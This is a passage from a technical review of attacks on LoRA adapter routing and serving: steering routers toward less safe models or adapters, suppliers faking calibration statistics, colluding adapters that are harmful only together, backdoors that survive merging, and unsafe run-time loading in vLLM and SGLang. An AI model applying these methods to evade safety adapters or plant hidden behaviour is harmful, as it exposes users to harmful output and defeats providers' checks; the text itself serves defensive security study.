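Pushing requests the other way, towards the weaker model, matters more for safety. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmful requests on the same four kinds of router. It used 50 harmful requests, each in its direct form and four disguised forms, for a total of 250 prompts. The strong model, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and the weaker model, Mixtral-8x7B, to 76%. The table shows the results for an attacker who could see the router's scores.

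| How the router decides | Share sent to the weaker model | Harmful answers | Harmful answers predicted from the routing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned match between questions and models | 50.0% → 96.2% | 42.8% → 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Similarity to past questions | 50.4% → 72.6% | 45.2% → 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Small trained classifier (BERT) | 50.0% → 61.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 50.0% → 47.8% | 40.4% → 39.5% | 41.8% |

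The last column comes from a simple calculation. If a share p of the prompts goes to the weaker model, and the added text changes nothing except the route, the rate of harmful answers should be

76p + 10.4(1 − p)

For the first router, p is 0.962 after the attack, which gives a predicted rate of 73.5%, compared with a measured rate of 73.4%. The other predictions are also within about two percentage points, so nearly all the harm came from the change of model. This suggests that, for any router, the damage from steering is roughly the share of requests an attacker can move multiplied by the difference in safety between the options.

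Results varied widely between routers. The attack had no effect on the Llama-based router, but a different attack that needed no access to the router raised its rate of harmful answers to 50.8%. Moving questions to a weaker model seems harder than moving them to a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unusual extra text makes a question look more complicated, so the router is more likely to send it to the strong model.

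It is less clear whether a user can control a router just by giving it instructions. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) treats instructions to the router, placed in the middle of an ordinary message, as a real threat. Plain instructions of this kind mostly failed when Shafran and colleagues tried them. But Zhang and colleagues cite a report that attackers got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 by adding a short everyday phrase, which sent harmful requests to a faster and less secure model. These accounts may all be right. The four open-source routers only produce a score, so they are unlikely to follow an instruction, while a router built from a general chat model might well follow one.

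Users can also influence a router over time, because some systems retrain their router on records of past requests and how well the answers turned out. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* argues, without testing this, that someone who sends many requests and can see or affect where they go may be able to bias the next version of the router. Among adapter routers, this would apply to learned gates that a provider keeps retraining on live traffic. It doesn't apply to SEQR and LoRAWeaver, which train no router.

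### How much of this applies to adapters

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of text-only attacks on a router that chooses among LoRA adapters. The results for model routers still apply to some degree, depending on how the adapter router works.

These attacks carry over best to routers that compare a request with stored examples, such as LoRARetriever and LoRAuter. One of the four model routers similarly compares a request with past questions, and Shafran and colleagues redirected 90% to 100% of the questions it would have sent to the weak model. A user may not need an attack, because these adapter routers are supposed to respond to the subject of a request. Adding a few paragraphs about medicine should make the router more likely to choose the medical adapter.

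Other adapter routers work inside the model and read its internal state for each token or at each matrix. They are more like mixture-of-experts models. *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) found that inputs alone can shift which experts process a request in those models, though only approximately. Users could probably get at most approximate control over LoRAWeaver too, since it chooses adapters separately at each of 64 matrices in Llama-2-7B. Getting it to choose one particular adapter at all 64 would be difficult, but an attacker might need that adapter at only some of them.

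Neither study of model routers shows how precisely a user could select a particular adapter. Both used only a weak and a strong model, and an attacker only had to push a score across a threshold to switch between them. In a collection of 48 adapters, moving a request away from one adapter doesn't determine which of the other 47 receives it. Avoiding a particular adapter is therefore easier than reaching one, and a user only needs to avoid an adapter if it is the one that refuses.

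The rough rule from the model routers also applies here. With *CLEAR* on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate of harmful answers is 31.75 percentage points higher with no safety adapter than with the gated system. If users could reword a fifth of harmful prompts so that they scored zero, the gated system's rate would rise by about 6 points. The rise would be larger if the new wording also made the base model more willing to answer.

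Someone other than the user can steer the router. Shafran and colleagues assume only that an attacker controls part of the prompt, and in their mathematics and multiple-choice tests the attacker's text came after fixed instructions from the application. Many applications put e-mails, web pages or uploaded files into the prompt. If the router reads them, whoever wrote them has some influence over which adapter handles the request. A provider can prevent much of this influence by routing on information that the application supplies, such as the task type or the customer's account.

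### Suppliers who attract traffic

An adapter supplier can change what the router compares other people's requests with, but can't edit the requests themselves. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) says the producer of a public adapter controls the training data, the training procedure, any testing before release, and the description on the hub. People who download the adapter receive its weights but can't independently verify how the producer made it.

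An adapter captures traffic when the router sends it requests that belong elsewhere. This can happen by accident, as it did with Fleshman and Van Durme's encyclopedia adapter. When their adapters had separate A matrices instead of a shared one, the adapters' corrections were similar enough in length for the router to tell the tasks apart. But the same researchers had trained all ten adapters, and suppliers on a public hub have no reason to keep theirs on a common scale.

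A supplier could also deliberately bias the router towards its own adapter. Multiplying every number in B by 10 makes every correction ten times as long, so a router that picks the longest correction would almost always favour that adapter. Fleshman and Van Durme's calibrated score removes this advantage only if the adapter's mean and standard deviation are accurate.

In the earlier example, adapter 2 (norm 4.0, mean 5.0, standard deviation 1.0) scored −1 and lost to adapter 1, which scored 2. Now suppose adapter 2's supplier provides the statistics, and declares a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The score becomes

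(4.0 − 1.0) / 1.0 = 3.0

and adapter 2 wins. The false mean adds 4 to its score on every token, whatever the request is about.

If the provider measures the statistics itself, multiplying the weights gains nothing. Let n be the adapter's norm on a token, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. Multiplying B by a positive number c multiplies all three by c, so the new score is

(cn − cμ) / (cσ) = c(n − μ) / (cσ) = (n − μ) / σ

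which is the old score. With c = 10, adapter 2 has a norm of 40, a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and it still scores −1.

Both results are deductions from the published rule, and nobody has demonstrated them as attacks. SEQR was not designed for open marketplaces, and Fleshman and Van Durme calculated the statistics themselves. The algebra also covers only a single matrix with a fixed input, whereas in a complete model a larger correction in one layer changes the input to the next.

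A supplier can still distort the measured statistics if it chooses the texts. A provider may have to ask the supplier for samples of the training data, and the supplier could send texts that barely activate the adapter. The provider would then measure a mean of 1.0, and adapter 2 would win just as it did with the false declaration. The provider could instead choose its own texts for the adapter's stated task, but these may resemble the training data less closely. Calibration also doesn't rule out an adapter that responds unusually strongly to one kind of request, because a few such requests hardly change its average.

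Some routers ignore scale when choosing adapters. Arrow, for example, compares directions of length 1. In LoRAWeaver, D Souza and colleagues note that an adapter's scaling factor cancels out of both the selection and the mixing strengths, but it still affects the output when the system applies the adapters. If LoRAWeaver gives two adapters a strength of 0.5 each, and one supplier has multiplied B by 10, that supplier's correction is ten times as large as it would have been. The supplier gets no additional requests this way, but has much more influence over the requests that arrive.

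LoRAWeaver's prototypes are a more promising target, because a supplier who provides the sample texts behind them can make those texts resemble popular requests instead of the adapter's real speciality. LoRARetriever depends on samples in the same way. LoRAuter instead tests every adapter on questions the operator has chosen, so a supplier who wants traffic needs an adapter that does well on those tests, and a false description doesn't help.

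Suppliers have the most control when they also provide part of the router. In PHAT-GOOSE, a method that D Souza and colleagues describe, every adapter has its own small gate, trained independently of the others. A supplier that trains this gate helps decide when the adapter runs.

*Trigger the Straggler* (2026) illustrates what control over a router can achieve, though in mixture-of-experts models. The attacker alters only a model's router weights, then publishes the model. When a request contains a secret trigger, the altered router sends 92.3% to 95.6% of the token assignments to experts the attacker chose, while it routes ordinary requests almost normally. Servers often spread the experts over several GPUs, and the attack concentrates the work on one of them. In live tests, the slowest triggered requests waited 1.43 times as long for their first token as the slowest ordinary ones, and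 throughput fell by 14%. A supplier who provides only A and B doesn't control the router, so this result applies only where a gate comes with the adapter or the model.

### What steering can gain

A user who can influence the choice benefits most directly from getting an adapter that refuses less, or no safety adapter at all. A supplier benefits most directly from having its adapter chosen for more requests. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger) can do harm only when the adapter containing it runs, so choosing that adapter more often exposes more people to it.

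Steering can also make the router select an adapter that the user has no right to use. Fleshman and Van Durme's design gives the router only the adapters that the user is allowed to access, so steering can't make it choose a forbidden one. If a provider instead puts every tenant's adapters into one candidate set, a question about the bank's internal procedures could make the router select the bank's private adapter, even if nobody names it.

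Cost is a weaker motive for influencing the choice of adapter than the choice of a whole model. For a matrix of 4096 by 4096, even a rank-128 adapter adds only about 6% to the number of multiplications, so steering users to a larger adapter won't multiply a provider's bill the way a switch to a much larger model can. It can still slow other tenants down, given the delays that Jaiswal and colleagues measured when adapters of different ranks shared a server. A user could also save money by influencing the choice if the provider charges extra for certain adapters.

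In systems that mix adapters, a user may want a particular combination. A request that is partly about law and partly about medicine can activate the adapters for both, and changing the balance of the text changes their strengths. With 48 adapters and two per request, there are 1,128 possible pairs, even before varying their strengths. A provider that tested each adapter separately may never have run most of those pairs, and a user who can influence the router can search for one that behaves badly.

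## Are adapters that are safe alone safe together?

Adapters that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, as simple arithmetic shows. A provider that tests adapters one at a time assumes this won't happen.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever a number, the refusal margin, is above zero. The base model's margin on some request is 1.0, and two adapters each lower it by 0.6. With either adapter alone the margin is

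1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4

and the model refuses. With both at full strength it is

1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2

and the model complies. Nothing is wrong with either adapter, and a provider testing them separately would admit both. The trouble is that each uses up more than half of a margin they have to share.

Safety also depends on the mixing weights. At half strength, each adapter lowers the margin by only 0.3, which leaves 0.4, and the model refuses again. Whenever the strengths add up to 1, as they do after a softmax, the combined margin is a weighted average of the margins with each adapter alone. For example, an adapter that leaves 0.4 and one that leaves 0.1, mixed at 0.7 and 0.3, give 0.31. An average can't be lower than its lowest value, so in this toy model a softmax router can't make an unsafe mixture out of safe adapters, but a system that adds them at full strength can.

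That would be very reassuring if real networks worked this way.

### Why the effects don't simply add

At any one matrix, the adapters' corrections add. But the network applies non-linear functions between matrices, and these can hide an effect until it is large enough. For example, a unit might output 0 until its input reaches 1, and then output the excess. If its input is normally 0 and each adapter raises it by 0.6, the output is 0 with either adapter alone, as in the base model, but 0.2 with both. Testing each adapter separately would not reveal this change.

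Stacking layers creates interactions even without such functions. Take two matrices in a row, W₁ and W₂, and let one adapter add P to the first while another adds Q to the second. Together the layers compute

(W₂ + Q)(W₁ + P) = W₂W₁ + QW₁ + W₂P + QP

Testing the first adapter alone covers W₂P, and testing the second alone covers QW₁. The term QP, the second adapter's response to the change made by the first, exists only when both are loaded. Most public adapters modify all the main matrices in every block, so a real pair has many such terms. Mixing the adapters' outputs instead of their matrices removes the cross terms within a layer, but not terms like QP.

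Averaging the adapters helps because, at half strength, the interaction term QP shrinks to a quarter of its size, while the single-adapter terms QW₁ and W₂P shrink only to half. But a large enough interaction can still raise or lower the refusal margin.

A router that chooses separately at each layer has another way to go wrong, and it needs no interaction at all. Say adapter E changes the margin by −0.8 in the early layers and +0.4 in the late ones, and adapter F does the reverse. Alone, each leaves a margin of 0.6. A router that applies E early and F late gets

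1.0 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6

even though only one adapter is active at any layer. LoRAWeaver makes its choices in this way, matrix by matrix. Nobody seems to have looked for this failure in it, so for now this is a deduction from a toy model.

Experiments have shown the opposite case, in which unsafe adapters are safer together. Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained a router that got mostly safe answers out of harmful adapters on Mistral-7B. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the same design raised the share of safe answers from 11.6% to 62.4%. The safe examples used to train the router don't explain the improvement on their own, because fine-tuning Mistral-7B directly on them left its safety score close to where it started. If one mixture can be that much safer than its adapters, there is no general reason why another couldn't be much less safe than its adapters.

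### What one adapter does by itself

An experimenter can attribute harm to a combination of adapters only after measuring how much harm each one does alone. Even a single adapter often does some harm that nobody intended. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested a range of attacks and defences under uniform conditions and found that entirely harmless training examples can weaken the safety behaviour of instruction-tuned models.

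Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this most systematically in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They merged each of three base models with an ordinary maths LoRA and, separately, with an "uncensored" fine-tune, whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse. They used four merging methods at five strengths, from 0.2 to 1.0, which produced 120 merged models. They tested each model on 400 HarmBench requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed that it was.

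As expected, the share of harmful answers rose steadily with the strength of the uncensored fine-tune, from 20% without it to 61% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 17% to 54% on Llama-3.1-8B. The maths LoRA did not make either model less safe. With it, the rates fell to as low as 9% and 7%, but the researchers traced most of this apparent improvement to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

Mistral-7B, by contrast, gave harmful answers to 48% of the requests before anything was added, and both additions raised the rate, to between 51% and 65%. The maths LoRA was nearly as bad as the uncensored fine-tune. In terms of the toy model, Mistral starts with so little margin that almost any change uses it up. So an adapter's safety on one base model is a poor guide to its safety on another.

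The choice of merging method hardly mattered here, with results from the four methods differing by at most 3.5 percentage points. But each of the 120 models contains only one added skill, so the experiment measures how the harm from a single addition grows with its strength. It can't show how two added skills interact.

### Accidents when two ordinary models meet

Several studies have merged pairs of ordinary models and tested them with plain harmful requests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tests all ten pairs from a pool of five task models. The merged models complied with almost none of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. The published figures are averages over the ten pairs and could hide an unsafe pair, but a single pair that complied with 50% of the requests would have raised the average by five percentage points.

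*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a deliberate attack but also includes merges of unaltered models for comparison. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests instruction-tuned models merged with models specialised in maths or code. The table shows both sets of results. The first three rows use AdvBench and the others use HarmBench. Ranges cover different merging methods.

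| Models in the merge | Harmful answers, each alone | Harmful answers, merged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat + Tulu 2 | 3.1%, 8.1% | 1.9% | Li, Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 chat + Tulu 3 | 1.0%, 1.9% | 3.1% | Li, Zhang and colleagues |
| Mistral chat + OpenChat | 25.0%, 21.9% | 24.0% | Li, Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct + maths model | 21.5%, 42.0% | 26.5–36.0% | Ma, Liu and colleagues |
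| Llama-3-8B Instruct + code model | 21.5%, 61.3% | 17.3–45.0% | Ma, Liu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B Instruct + maths model | 54.8%, 46.0% | 55.8–63.8% | Ma, Liu and colleagues |

In four of the six rows, every merged model did at least as well as the worse of its two parents. The Llama 3 merge did worse than its worse parent, but only by 1.2 points, or about six of AdvBench's 520 prompts.

The last row is the one real candidate for accidental harm from composition. Two of the merging methods produced models that were 7 to 9 points worse than either parent. On a second test, SORRY-Bench, one of those methods reached 79.8%, against 69.6% for the worse parent. But plain addition of the weight changes, which is what a serving engine does, came out only one point above the worse parent on HarmBench and level with it on SORRY-Bench. Most of the extra damage therefore came from cleverer merging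 methods that a server wouldn't normally use. (The method that Ma, Liu and colleagues propose, which shields safety-related weights, brought the HarmBench rate down to 16%.)

The parents in that row were also hardly safe alone, since each answered about half of the harmful requests. The table shows no serious accidental loss of safety from combining models that were reasonably safe to begin with.

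### Losing a safety skill without losing refusal

A refusal test can miss other kinds of damage. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion weights. One version graded medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and got 77.0% right. The other learned to refuse disguised harmful requests and refused 88.0% of them. They then merged the two versions in equal proportions, using four methods.

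Refusal persisted in every case, at 81.1% to 85.3%, but accuracy in grading harm fell to between 0.6% and 12.9%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. A provider that tested only refusal would have concluded that the merge had gone well.

The two sets of weight changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't directly oppose each other. But the refusal model's changes were four to five times as large in every layer, partly because it had trained on 262,000 examples and the grader on 9,000. One of the four methods, TIES, discards small changes and, where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, keeps those on the larger side. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), describes TIES as particularly valuable for models aligned to conflicting values, because it preserves the dominant signal in each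 weight. Here it preserved the refusal model's larger changes, and grading accuracy was 0.6%.

Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples so that the two sides had equal data. Grading still didn't recover (20.0% at best), and refusal now got worse too. The refusal model alone refused 77.0% of the attacks, while the merged models refused between 29.2% and 69.2%, depending on the merging method. The original Gemma model, without this training, refuses 28.7%, so the worst merge removed almost all of the benefit.

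These were full fine-tunes of one very small model, and I wouldn't put weight on the exact percentages elsewhere.

In general, a safety adapter with small weight changes may have little effect when combined with a task adapter that has large ones, even if the two don't conflict. A supplier could deliberately create this imbalance by scaling up its adapter's weight changes.

Combining adapters can also make a model safer. *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) describes mixing a task adapter that had lost its safeguards with an adapter trained on safety data. Harmfulness was highest with the task adapter alone and fell when the safety adapter was added. The reduction was moderate with the task adapter at a strength of 0.7 and the safety adapter at 0.3.

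Apart from the router built by Hashemzadeh and colleagues, that is the only experiment so far in this section that mixes LoRA adapters with each other, and one of its two adapters was harmful from the start. Refusal rates are missing for pairs of ordinary LoRA adapters mixed as a server would mix them. Anyone who measures them will have to check the adapters first, because Aharon, Glazer and Aharon found in *Audit Before You Merge* that faulty files on public hubs, such as adapters made for a different version of the base model, inflate measured interference by about 10 percentage points.

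### Adapters built to be harmful together

Accidental interactions between adapters seem fairly mild, but an attacker can search for interactions that ordinary training rarely produces. A composition attack uses adapters that behave safely alone but harmfully when loaded together. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) demonstrated such an attack on the open models Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma2-2B-It.

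The attacker in this study uploads adapters to a public hub and has a copy of the base model's weights, but can't alter the base model, the hub's checks or the software that runs the adapters. A user downloads the set and adds the adapters together in the standard way, which the attacker might encourage by advertising the adapters for use together. The combination itself is the trigger, so once the set is loaded, the model answers harmful requests from anyone, without any special wording.

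In the main test, one adapter handled writing style and the other mathematics. On Qwen2.5-7B, neither adapter alone led to any harmful answers on AdvBench. With both loaded, the attack success rate was 100% when judged by Llama Guard 3 and 91.1% when judged by the HarmBench classifier. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because when Ma, Shi and colleagues compared the same two judges with human labels, the HarmBench classifier matched the labels much more closely and Llama Guard flagged too many answers as harmful. On Llama3-8B, the attack success rate with both adapters was 98.2%.

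The attacker used other AdvBench prompts to prepare the adapters, which inflates these success rates. Rates were lower on HarmBench but followed the same pattern.

Users would have had little reason to reject any of the individual adapters. Each improved the model's performance on its advertised subject, and general knowledge scores stayed close to the base model's. The model refused between 0.4% and 3.0% of harmless requests in every configuration, including the harmful one.

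Ding also paired each of the two adapters with an ordinary coding adapter. These mismatched pairs stayed about as safe as the coding adapter alone, which rules out the idea that the two adapters would have failed with any partner. It also means that a provider can't detect such an adapter by testing it with a few random partners.

Inspecting the weights didn't reliably identify the colluding adapters either. Safe LoRA, a method that scores how well an adapter's weight changes line up with a model's safety training, gave a harmless adapter the highest scores and an openly harmful one the lowest. The colluding adapters mostly scored in between, but all the scores were too close together to separate them cleanly.

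Splitting the harm across more adapters made each one look safer, up to a point. On Llama3-8B, a single harmful adapter was easy to catch because its success rate was high. With two adapters, the individual rates fell to roughly the base model's level while the joint rate stayed high. A third lowered the individual rates slightly more, and a fourth made almost no further difference. The adapters in a larger set are also less likely to end up together, so Ding considers two or three the practical choice for an attacker.

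### The same effect in image models

A pair of adapters can also change behaviours other than refusal. *LoRango* (2026) tests text-to-image models, where people routinely load several adapters at once to combine a subject with a style. The attacker again knows the base model and publishes two adapters that look useful. When a user loads both at fixed strengths, the model draws something the user didn't ask for.

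The matched pair produced the attacker's result in 97.9% of images on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 98.7% on the larger SDXL. The adapters loaded alone did so in 2.8% to 4.6% of images, and harmless adapters never did. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 3,000 images for each of these figures. Smaller tests covered changes to an object's identity, the overall style, materials and the structure of the scene, and each kind of change worked at least 98% of the time.

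With four adapter pairs, loading two adapters from different pairs triggered the behaviour in only 0.50% of cases. Each adapter needs its specific partner to trigger the behaviour, as in Ding's experiment.

Loading extra adapters didn't weaken the attack much, which is a more worrying result for a server with a large collection. With four unrelated adapters also loaded, the attack still worked 87% to 99% of the time. It also worked 95% to 100% of the time, without retraining, on RealVisXL, a model derived from SDXL. The attack activated on two newer designs, SD3 and FLUX, but those results are preliminary because the tests used only 20 samples per condition.

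### Does averaging protect against an attack?

Both of these attacks load the adapters at fixed strengths chosen in advance. Averaging does not guarantee safety against an attacker who has planned for it, although it looked safer in the toy model. Li, Zhang and colleagues designed an attack on merged whole models, where averaging is common. After merging, their altered models gave harmful answers to between 71.9% and 85.4% of AdvBench prompts across the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for ordinary merges of the same models.

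The attack was less stealthy than its description suggests. The researchers call the altered models about as safe as the originals before merging, which is fair for Mistral but not for the two Llama chat models. Before merging, the altered Llama 3 model gave harmful answers 23.3% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original, and the Llama 2 model's rate rose from 3.1% to 26.3%. A basic refusal test on each model would have caught both. Where the researchers hadn't fixed the merging settings in advance, they searched for the most harmful ones, so the rates after merging are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

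### A backdoor that survives merging

The attacks above spread the harm across a set of adapters. A simpler threat is a single bad adapter whose backdoor still works after it is combined with good ones. *LoRATK* (2025) reports that a backdoor adapter, trained once, can be merged with many different task adapters and keep its hidden behaviour, while the task adapters keep their skills. An attacker can therefore spread one backdoor through a catalogue of useful adapters with little effort.

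*LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, illustrates what such a backdoor does. On Llama-2-7B, an infected maths adapter inserted a chosen company's name into 92.5% of answers about a different company, while a clean adapter never did. Accuracy on maths questions was 29.9% with the infected adapter and 30.2% with the clean one, so a customer using the adapter for maths would not have noticed the backdoor.

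They also found a likely reason why the two functions coexist so easily. Removing the adapter's changes to one type of layer cut the rate of inserted names to 35% without much loss of maths accuracy. The backdoor and the skill evidently sat in largely separate parts of the adapter, so an added adapter that disturbs neither part will leave both working.

Here the adapter is faulty by itself, so a tester who knew the trigger could expose it without loading any other adapter. In a composition attack, no input would expose either of the colluding adapters when tested alone, because each one refuses.

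### Counting the combinations

If the harm exists only in combination, the direct way to find it is to test the combinations. The number of pairs among N adapters is N(N − 1)/2, and the number of triples is N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6. For a hub with 10,000 adapters, that makes

- 49,995,000 pairs
- 166,616,670,000 triples, or about 167 billion

If a safety test takes one minute on one GPU, which is optimistic, testing 10,000 adapters separately would take a week. Testing every pair would take 95 years, or 35 days on a thousand GPUs. Testing every triple on the same thousand GPUs would take 317 years. Every upload also adds more combinations to test, and the next one would add 10,000 pairs and 49,995,000 triples.

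Ding concludes from figures like these that exhaustive checking is intractable. That is right for a public hub, even though adapters combine only with others made for the same base model. Kliukovkin counted 7,051 public adapters for seven base models. They would form about 25 million pairs if they could all combine, and about 3.5 million if they were split evenly among the base models. A provider can have far fewer combinations to check. With 20 adapters, it has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and could test them all in less than a day.

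Those counts assume one fixed strength per adapter. With five possible strengths each, every pair can produce 25 models. When a learned gate sets new strengths for every token, testers cannot list all the combinations and can only sample them.

### How far the attack results reach

The language models in Ding's tests have between 2 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest current systems. We can't assume that larger models are either safer or more exposed, because Li, Liu and colleagues found that the success of fine-tuning attacks depends heavily on the model and doesn't rise steadily with size. Some attacks that worked on older models were less effective on newer ones, and a backdoor that reportedly transferred almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely on those with 1 to 4 billion weights.

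All the attackers in these studies know the base model's weights. This is realistic for most public adapters, because they are made for open models that anyone can download. The results may not apply to a company that keeps its base model private and accepts adapters from outside, because nobody in these studies tried to build a colluding set without seeing the weights.

The bigger gap concerns routers, because Ding and *LoRango* both add adapters at fixed strengths, usually full strength for each. A softmax router would give two equally suitable adapters 0.5 each, and Ding reports no attack success rate at that setting. A map of the model's behaviour at different strengths shows the harmful region extending some way around the full-strength pair, so small deviations probably don't break the attack. It is an open question whether the attack still works when both strengths are halved, or what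 happens when a router gives each token only one adapter and the two adapters interact only through the KV cache.

Finally, the danger is confined to systems that combine adapters after checking them individually. A server that applies one adapter per request, as vLLM's documented interface does, never combines the harmful pair. An attacker also gains nothing by merging the pair into a single file before uploading it, because an ordinary test of that file would show that the model complies with nearly every request.

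In such a system, chance would rarely bring a particular pair of adapters together, but routers select adapters by relevance. A request to solve a maths problem in verse could therefore activate a pair like Ding's, one for writing style and one for maths. The request could come from an innocent user, or from the supplier who uploaded both adapters and knows which subjects to mention.

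## What can go wrong when adapters are loaded and replaced at run time?

Many serving engines can add, remove or replace adapters while they run, so the weights behind an adapter's name can change after the provider tests them. Even if the provider has tested every adapter and every pair, the results apply only to the weights that were tested.

### How an adapter gets onto a running server

In the simplest setup, the operator lists the adapters when starting the server, and the list stays fixed until the next restart. According to Kliukovkin, KServe, a system for running models on clusters, works this way. vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA Dynamo also have endpoints (server addresses that accept commands) for loading and unloading adapters at run time. NVIDIA's NIM checks for new adapters at regular intervals, and Ray Serve loads them on demand.

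Loading adapters at run time lets a provider update them without restarting the server. If 50 tenants each updated an adapter once a week, and the provider restarted the server for each update, all of them would face about seven restarts a day.

In vLLM, a load command contains a name for the adapter and the path to its files. Once the command succeeds, requests can select the adapter by that name. Run-time loading is off by default, and vLLM's developers warn that it should be used in production only in "an isolated, fully trusted environment", which a server shared by competing tenants is unlikely to be.

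### Who can give the command

Loading an adapter can affect everyone's requests, whereas naming one that is already loaded affects only the caller's own request. If someone replaces the bank's adapter, the bank's customers get different answers even though its application sends the same requests. If someone unloads the adapter, those requests fail. If the application then falls back on the base model, it also loses any safety training the adapter contained.

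vLLM can require an API key, a password that programs send with their requests. But vLLM's *Security* guide lists the chat endpoint and the adapter-loading endpoint under the same key. If a provider switches on run-time loading and gives tenants that key so they can send prompts, they can load adapters too. The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a separate server that receives outside requests and forwards only the permitted kinds. Only trusted administrators should be able to reach the loading endpoints.

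The key doesn't protect the whole server, so blocking those endpoints alone is not enough. An endpoint for updating the model's weights works without the key, and so does one that runs the same inference functions as the protected endpoints. vLLM also has an optional second interface, on its own port, with no authentication. The proxy therefore needs to block everything except a list of allowed endpoints, and a firewall has to stop callers from bypassing the proxy.

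### When a request fetches the adapter

vLLM can also load an adapter without an explicit load command. If a request names an adapter the server doesn't have, a plugin called a resolver can look for it. The resolver for local files searches a chosen directory for a folder with the requested name. The resolver for Hugging Face works from a list of permitted repositories, and if the name in the request points to an adapter inside one of them, the server downloads it. In both cases the adapter then stays available for other requests.

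An ordinary user's request can therefore load an adapter, which is normally an administrator's task. Restricting the loading endpoints doesn't prevent this, because the user never calls them. The user can choose only from permitted repositories on the hub, but anyone who can upload to one of those can add new weights that the server could load. vLLM's developers describe remote downloads as insecure and unsuitable for production.

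Local folders carry a milder version of the same risk, since a single request can run a rejected or half-finished adapter left in the directory. If the operator has set up several resolvers, vLLM uses the first match, so it can load an adapter from one location instead of the intended adapter with the same name in another.

The documentation includes a sample resolver for Amazon's S3 storage that inserts the requested name into both the remote and the local path without checking it. An operator who copies the sample has to add the check. A safer resolver would look the name up in a fixed table of approved adapters and refuse anything else.

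Even approved adapters can cause problems if a caller requests too many. The median adapter in Kliukovkin's census was 160 mebibytes. At that size, requesting a thousand different adapters would make the server fetch about 156 gibibytes. Those adapters would also compete with other tenants' adapters for memory. Limiting downloads per caller would contain both problems.

### New weights under an old name

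vLLM's load command has an option to replace an adapter in place, keeping its name. It exists mainly for reinforcement learning, where a training process keeps improving an adapter while the server generates text with it.

The option causes problems when other parts of the system treat the adapter's name as proof of approval. Suppose the clinic's adapter passes a safety test on Monday and an engineer loads new weights under the same name on Tuesday. The clinic's application keeps working and any permissions attached to the name still apply, but Monday's test did not cover the new weights. Earlier experiments on fine-tuning found that ordinary retraining can weaken refusals even when nobody acts in bad faith.

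Because the swap doesn't interrupt requests in progress, an answer could begin with the old weights and finish with the new ones. A new request could also match KV cache blocks that the old weights produced, if the replacement keeps the old adapter's identifier. Unless the engine clears those blocks or gives each version its own identifier, the answer comes from a mixture of two versions that nobody has tested together.

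### Adapters that load without an error and don't work

An adapter can load without an error and still not work. Adapters for mixture-of-experts models come in two layouts, one with separate matrices for each expert and one that stacks the experts. An operator can set a vLLM server to accept both, but the server then relies on the caller to declare the layout and doesn't inspect the file. A wrong declaration puts the weights in the wrong places, and the model produces garbage with no error at load time. If the operator doesn't allow mixed layouts, vLLM takes the layout from the base model, and the adapter has to match it.

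An adapter that produces garbage is easy to spot in a chat window, but other faulty adapters leave the text fluent. Aharon and colleagues rejected two adapters while assembling a set of four for Llama 3.1, because one changed nothing and the other was for a different base model. In a second set of four, for Mistral-7B, two failed the same audit. These samples are small, but such faults are evidently not rare on public hubs.

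An adapter that has no effect once loaded is especially dangerous if it was meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, because the server reports success and the answers read well even though the protection is missing. A provider could catch this by sending a few fixed prompts after every load and comparing the output with stored results from the tested adapter.

### Security flaws in the engines

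Few published advisories concern adapters. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* (2026) lists 37 for vLLM in 2026, and none of the summaries mentions adapter loading. Many concern crashes or the handling of images, audio and video. Researchers may have looked elsewhere, so the scarcity of adapter advisories isn't strong evidence that the adapter code is sound.

A much more serious case involved SGLang, in which CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six flaws on 30 July 2026. One was in an endpoint that loads an adapter from data sent in the request. The data can use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers, and SGLang's filter for dangerous contents was incomplete, so someone without a password could run commands on the server. A second flaw allowed the same through a command that updates model weights from a file. A third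 exposed API keys when the operator had set only an administrator's key.

The adapter doesn't have to work as an adapter in such an attack, so testing its answers would not protect against it. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026) list all SGLang versions up to 0.5.15 as affected by the first two flaws. No patch existed at publication, and CERT/CC advised operators to isolate the service, disable unused endpoints and switch off a setting that allows pickle for internal messages.

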